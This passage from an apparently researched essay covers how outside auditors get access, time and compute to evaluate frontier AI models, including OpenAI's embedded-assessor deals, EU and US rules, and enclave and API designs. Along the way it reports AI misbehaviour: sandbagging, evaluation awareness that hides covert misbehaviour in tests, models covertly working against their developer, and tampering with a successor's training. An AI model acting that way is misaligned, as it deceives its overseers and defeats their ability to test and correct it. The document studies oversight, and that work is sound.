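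The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the data. For the first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this set was incomplete, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. They then took 100 random messages, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check took little effort, and other auditors could use it whenever a developer hands over two sets of records that should match. It cannot detect messages missing from both sets.

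OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, whereas the private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

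### Apollo Research's case for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model, shortly before release, come too late. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its public release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. Evaluation awareness can also distort test results.

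The breach at Hugging Face supports the argument about timing, since an unreleased prototype was the main cause. An auditor with the weights can look for evaluation awareness in the activations, but can't learn about a company's monitors from the weights. Apollo Research therefore wants embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee.

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), the companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic pledged first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

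Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that a company should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This is an ordinary precaution for a security flaw that others could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, because they cannot protect themselves until they know about it.

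### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining their behaviour.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
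| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints it can query, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts |

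Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI has to approve, will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI pays for the compute but not for the work. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

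Goodfire comes closest to having the weights, since it will examine the models' internals. But its work is the least like an audit because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

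The rules on publication are looser than in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which made even their own terms confidential. Apollo Research may describe the conditions it works under. It plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

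Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face breach was such a model, and Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, but the public will not see them.

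### Criticism and the companies' reasons

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the projects' narrow scope. By her reading, only two of the four assessors may talk to employees, and none can read the staff's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

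A rule like this makes process claims especially hard to check. An employee who knows that the company ignored a warning during training is unlikely to raise it with a manager listening. An evaluator can search training records without the employee's help, but has to know what to look for, and the developer decides which records to provide.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In an earlier explanation of outside testing, OpenAI said it asked outsiders only to review its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, rather than repeat it, because few of them have the infrastructure to do so.

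That reason does not apply to most of what the critics want. Reading messages and interviewing staff take almost no compute, and OpenAI already pays for the compute that Transluce uses. Confidentiality is a better reason, since evaluators who read everything would learn training methods that competitors would want. It can justify redacting those methods from a report, but it is a weaker justification for withholding results about how an internal model behaves, because an evaluator could describe many of those results without revealing how OpenAI trained the model.

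### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for evidence that anyone does. It collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports published since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Casper was also the first author of the 2024 paper on black-box access.

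Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They found some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211, but only one case of binding action.

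The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, or may have already known about them. Companies can be more open, at least about criticism of their methods. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

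An evaluator can sometimes detect an unannounced fix by repeating the test that the model failed. This is easy with open-weight models, because the old version remains available and the evaluator can run both versions with identical settings. With a closed model, the developer may have withdrawn the old version, and a better result on the new one could come from a change to the model or from a filter in front of it. If the original finding concerned a model that the company never released, an outsider cannot repeat the test unless the company grants access again.

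## Proposals for giving auditors access and compute

An outsider who wants to examine a closed model needs the developer's permission, and until recently the developer alone decided the terms. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to change that. Most of their proposals describe in some detail what an auditor may do with a model, but don't specify whose processors the auditor will use or who will pay for them.

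### Structured access

*Structured access* means letting outsiders perform particular operations on a model, such as fine-tuning it or reading its activations, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Toby Shevlane described the idea in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model outright. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager asked which operations outside researchers need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels that each combine what evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time.

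| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on the model | Prompts, chains of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | The system prompt, topics left out of the training data | Also how the developer ran its own evaluations | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data |
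| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities | Releases that depend on the result |

Casper and colleagues classed fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues put it in Level 2, one level below white-box access, and customers can already fine-tune some closed models through an API. Including fine-tuning makes Level 2 much more useful than Level 1 to an auditor who suspects sandbagging, since a short fine-tune exposed hidden abilities that prompting had missed. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the white-box methods of Level 3 on a closed model. Ten months later, Goodfire reached an agreement to study the internals of OpenAI's models.

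None of the levels includes a compute budget. An evaluator could have every permission in Level 3 but only enough compute to run a few hundred prompts.

### How long evaluators get

The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. A drawback of long evaluations is that the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

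How much an auditor can do in 20 business days depends heavily on compute. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a model cannot break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, and each attempt takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the auditor runs one attempt at a time, day and night for four weeks, it completes 43. Even if they all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 7%. If the auditor runs 16 at a time, it completes almost 700, and the upper limit falls to about 0.4% if they all fail.

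Better access can save some of this time. For example, token probabilities let an evaluator get a precise result from fewer samples. Extra information is less helpful on a short deadline, because the evaluator has no time to read it.

### Where the computation runs

Auditors and developers can divide the work in several ways. The payment column describes the usual or most likely arrangement, since few proposals specify one.

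| Arrangement | Who pays for the compute | What the auditor can run | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended API | The developer, through free credits, or the auditor, by the token | The operations the developer offers | That the service runs the named model and keeps no record of the tests |
| Auditor's code on the developer's machines | The developer | Any code the developer approves | That the code ran unaltered on the right model |
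| Secure enclave | Whoever provides the hardware | Mostly benchmarks so far | The maker of the chip |
| Shared research infrastructure | A public funder | Experiments on the internals of the hosted models | The operator |
| Visit to the developer's premises | The developer | Whatever the agreement covers | The developer's devices and its choice of material |

Hosted services already offer fine-tuning through an API for open-weight models as large as Kimi K3, so model size does not prevent it. The developer of a closed model could offer auditors the same service.

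Activations are harder to deliver because there are so many of them. Kimi K3 produces 7,168 numbers per token in each of its 93 layers, or about 1.3 megabytes per token at 2 bytes each. For 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, that comes to 13 terabytes, more than eight times the size of the model. If the auditor needs only the activations at the last token of each prompt, the total falls to 13 gigabytes.

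An auditor can avoid the transfer by sending code to the developer, which runs it on the model and returns only the results, such as a probe's scores. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) discusses a design of this kind, the "flexible query API". It permits many kinds of audit, but the developer has to read and approve all the code, and so learns exactly what the auditor is looking for. The auditor also has to trust the returned results, although the interactive proofs described earlier could help if the auditor can redo a random sample of the work.

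A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a processor that hides the data inside it even from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so the developer can confirm that the program will not copy the weights, and the auditor can confirm that the results come from the agreed test. Bucknall and colleagues describe a working pilot, but it could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator learned the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time.

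Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered enclaves the most promising way to protect both sides' data, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. That doubt looks dated, because NVIDIA's H100 offers this kind of protection and its 80 gigabytes of memory can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight. For a model like Kimi K3, the protection would have to cover at least eight processors and the connections between them. Other cryptographic methods are further off. For example, Tlaie and Farrell judged homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, far from ready for modern language models.

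The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared processors. Researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's activations during a forward pass. It has hosted the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is about a seventh the size of Kimi K3. Sharing suits auditors with little compute because most need a large model only for short periods. At $75 an hour, a B300 server that keeps Kimi K3 loaded all year costs about $657,000. Split among 50 groups, that is about $13,000 each, roughly what one group would pay to rent the server for a week. The groups would have to queue for the processors, and fine-tuning would need separate arrangements so that one group's changes did not affect another's results.

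Tlaie and Farrell preferred visits to the developer's premises, because the weights never leave the building, but called them "currently unfeasible". They were thinking mainly of foreign inspectors. No international body has the authority to send them, and governments would fear espionage. Voluntary visits were easier to arrange, as METR's work at Anthropic and the agreements with OpenAI showed in 2026.

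### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons for caution. The weights of a leading model are worth a lot of money, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Even limited access can leak secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite work showing that token probabilities can reveal the width of a model's layers. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards for a cyberattack. Developers also have to take staff off other work to supervise the evaluation.

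The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends that assessors get only "the minimum information necessary" and that developers protect training data and weights. It accepts that an assessor repeating a developer's tests may need access to the model. But the auditor often cannot tell in advance which information will be necessary, and the developer has an interest in defining it narrowly.

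Tlaie and Farrell reply by matching safeguards to particular threats, from a carelessly published password to a state intelligence service. They recommend separate accounts with limited permissions, tamper-evident logs, isolated networks and limits on data transfer. Transfer limits are very effective against theft of a large model. At one megabit a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 144 days, so a thief could take less than a fifth of the model during a four-week audit. Transferring the 13 gigabytes of last-token activations would take about 30 hours. Transfer limits protect trade secrets much less well, because a clever training method may fit on one page. For these, Tlaie and Farrell rely on confidentiality agreements and penalties, with exceptions for whistleblowers.

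The argument for accepting the remaining risk is that prompts alone may give misleading results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, supports this argument with evidence of evaluation awareness. When researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a related test, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary API access does not allow.

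Reading the chain of thought isn't always enough either. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, but its activations indicated unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants access to *steerable endpoints*, versions of the model in which the developer can suppress the internal signal that it is being tested. Earlier experiments on smaller models showed that steering does not always work, but without this access an outsider cannot try it.

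Apollo Research also proposes that if a company's own evaluators used some form of access, outsiders should get an equivalent unless the company can show that they do not need it. This parity rule avoids a fixed list of techniques that would soon be out of date. However, it covers kinds of access and not amounts, so a company that ran 10,000 steered tests could offer outsiders the same endpoint with enough credit for 100. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments to protect the developer's secrets but does not discuss who would pay for the computation.

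### What auditors need to hide

Auditors also have reason to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without making it safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need such signs, because it usually knows which queries come from the auditor and controls the model that answers them.

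They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅.

The activations of a closed model are a typical example. A second problem arises if the evaluator's private information, P_E, overlaps with what the owner needs from the evaluator, R_M. For example, the owner may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the tests. Bucknall and colleagues call the situation a *mutual privacy* problem when both overlaps exist.

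They argue that existing arrangements mostly protect the developer. An API lets the developer record every question. Some companies promise certain customers not to keep their data, but evaluators may have no way to check this. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 and held back the fully private set. Working on the developer's devices, as Transluce has agreed to do at OpenAI, exposes even more of the auditor's methods.

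An auditor who holds the weights does not have this problem, as CAISI's private test of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. For a closed model, a trusted intermediary could hold the weights and run the auditor's tests without showing the weights to the auditor or the tests to the developer. One B300 server would be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3. Bucknall and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be political, because developers would have to give up some control.

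Secrecy also has drawbacks for the auditor. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that better access and information could give evaluators much of the same benefit, though evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

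### What the rules require

The European Union gives its regulator the strongest rights. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can demand access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code", and fine a company that refuses. Article 92 does not mention weights or compute.

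The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) came into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under it, the Commission may ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and any access the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging, which addresses the auditor's privacy concerns. It can also set minimum speeds for the service, which in effect entitles it to use some of the developer's processors, though the provision does not settle who pays for them.

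These rights belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university group or a nonprofit cannot use them on its own initiative.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the inclusion of weights in the draft but asked for several additions. Uuk wanted experts to be required to declare conflicts of interest, and the final regulation includes this duty. Uuk also asked for an evaluation period that matches the complexity and risk of the model. The final text sets a deadline for the developer to grant access, but no minimum period for the experts to use it. Finally, Uuk wanted evaluators to have versions of the model with and without safeguards. The regulation does not name these versions, but the right to employee-level access would probably cover both.

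The EU's code of practice is the only one of these rules to cover compute budgets directly. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluators adequate compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, along with adequate staffing and engineering support, and not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Access can include activations and gradients "as appropriate", but the code does not list a copy of the weights. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

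| | Weights | Compute | Time | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Deadline for granting access | Commission may appoint experts |
| Regulation 2026/1755 | Commission may request them | Minimum speeds, no budget | Deadline for granting access | Experts must be independent |
| EU code of practice | Activations and gradients "as appropriate" | "Adequate" budget | At least 20 business days in most cases | "Adequate" staffing |
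| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only as something to secure | None for auditors | None for auditors | None for auditors |

The two American state laws, in New York and California, give auditors no right of access. New York's bill originally required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither state's final law does. Both laws instead require developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased weights. California's law has similar provisions. It also provides for initial planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might one day help auditors examine open-weight models but gives them no access to closed ones. The New York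 law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Federal bills would go further by making audits compulsory. The Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would require two audits a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). If each audit took 20 working days, a single team would need 160 working days a year to audit all four companies. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July and includes audits and transparency reports. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the larger bill. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI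 models*).

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require outside audits. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

An audit requirement can achieve little if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of hiring software but seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. A federal audit law could fail in the same way if it let developers decide what auditors may run and for how long.

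### Access without a budget

A right to the weights is of little use to an auditor who has no machine to run them on. An auditor with only an office computer could do little beyond static analysis on a model the size of Kimi K3. Four weeks on a B300 server would cost about $50,000 and allow most of the experiments on activations and small adapters. Full fine-tuning for the same period would cost about $1.1 million.

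API access without enough tokens can be worse than no access, because a test that stops too early can falsely reassure auditors, as AISI's results on The Last Ones showed.

The simplest solution is for developers to pay, as the EU code envisages, but this can compromise the auditor's independence. Uuk criticised the draft EU regulation for not covering ties such as research funding and access to computing, and would bar anyone who currently has such a tie from serving as one of the Commission's experts. Under that rule, an organisation could not take the role while it was using free tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the Commission or another public funder would have to pay for its compute.
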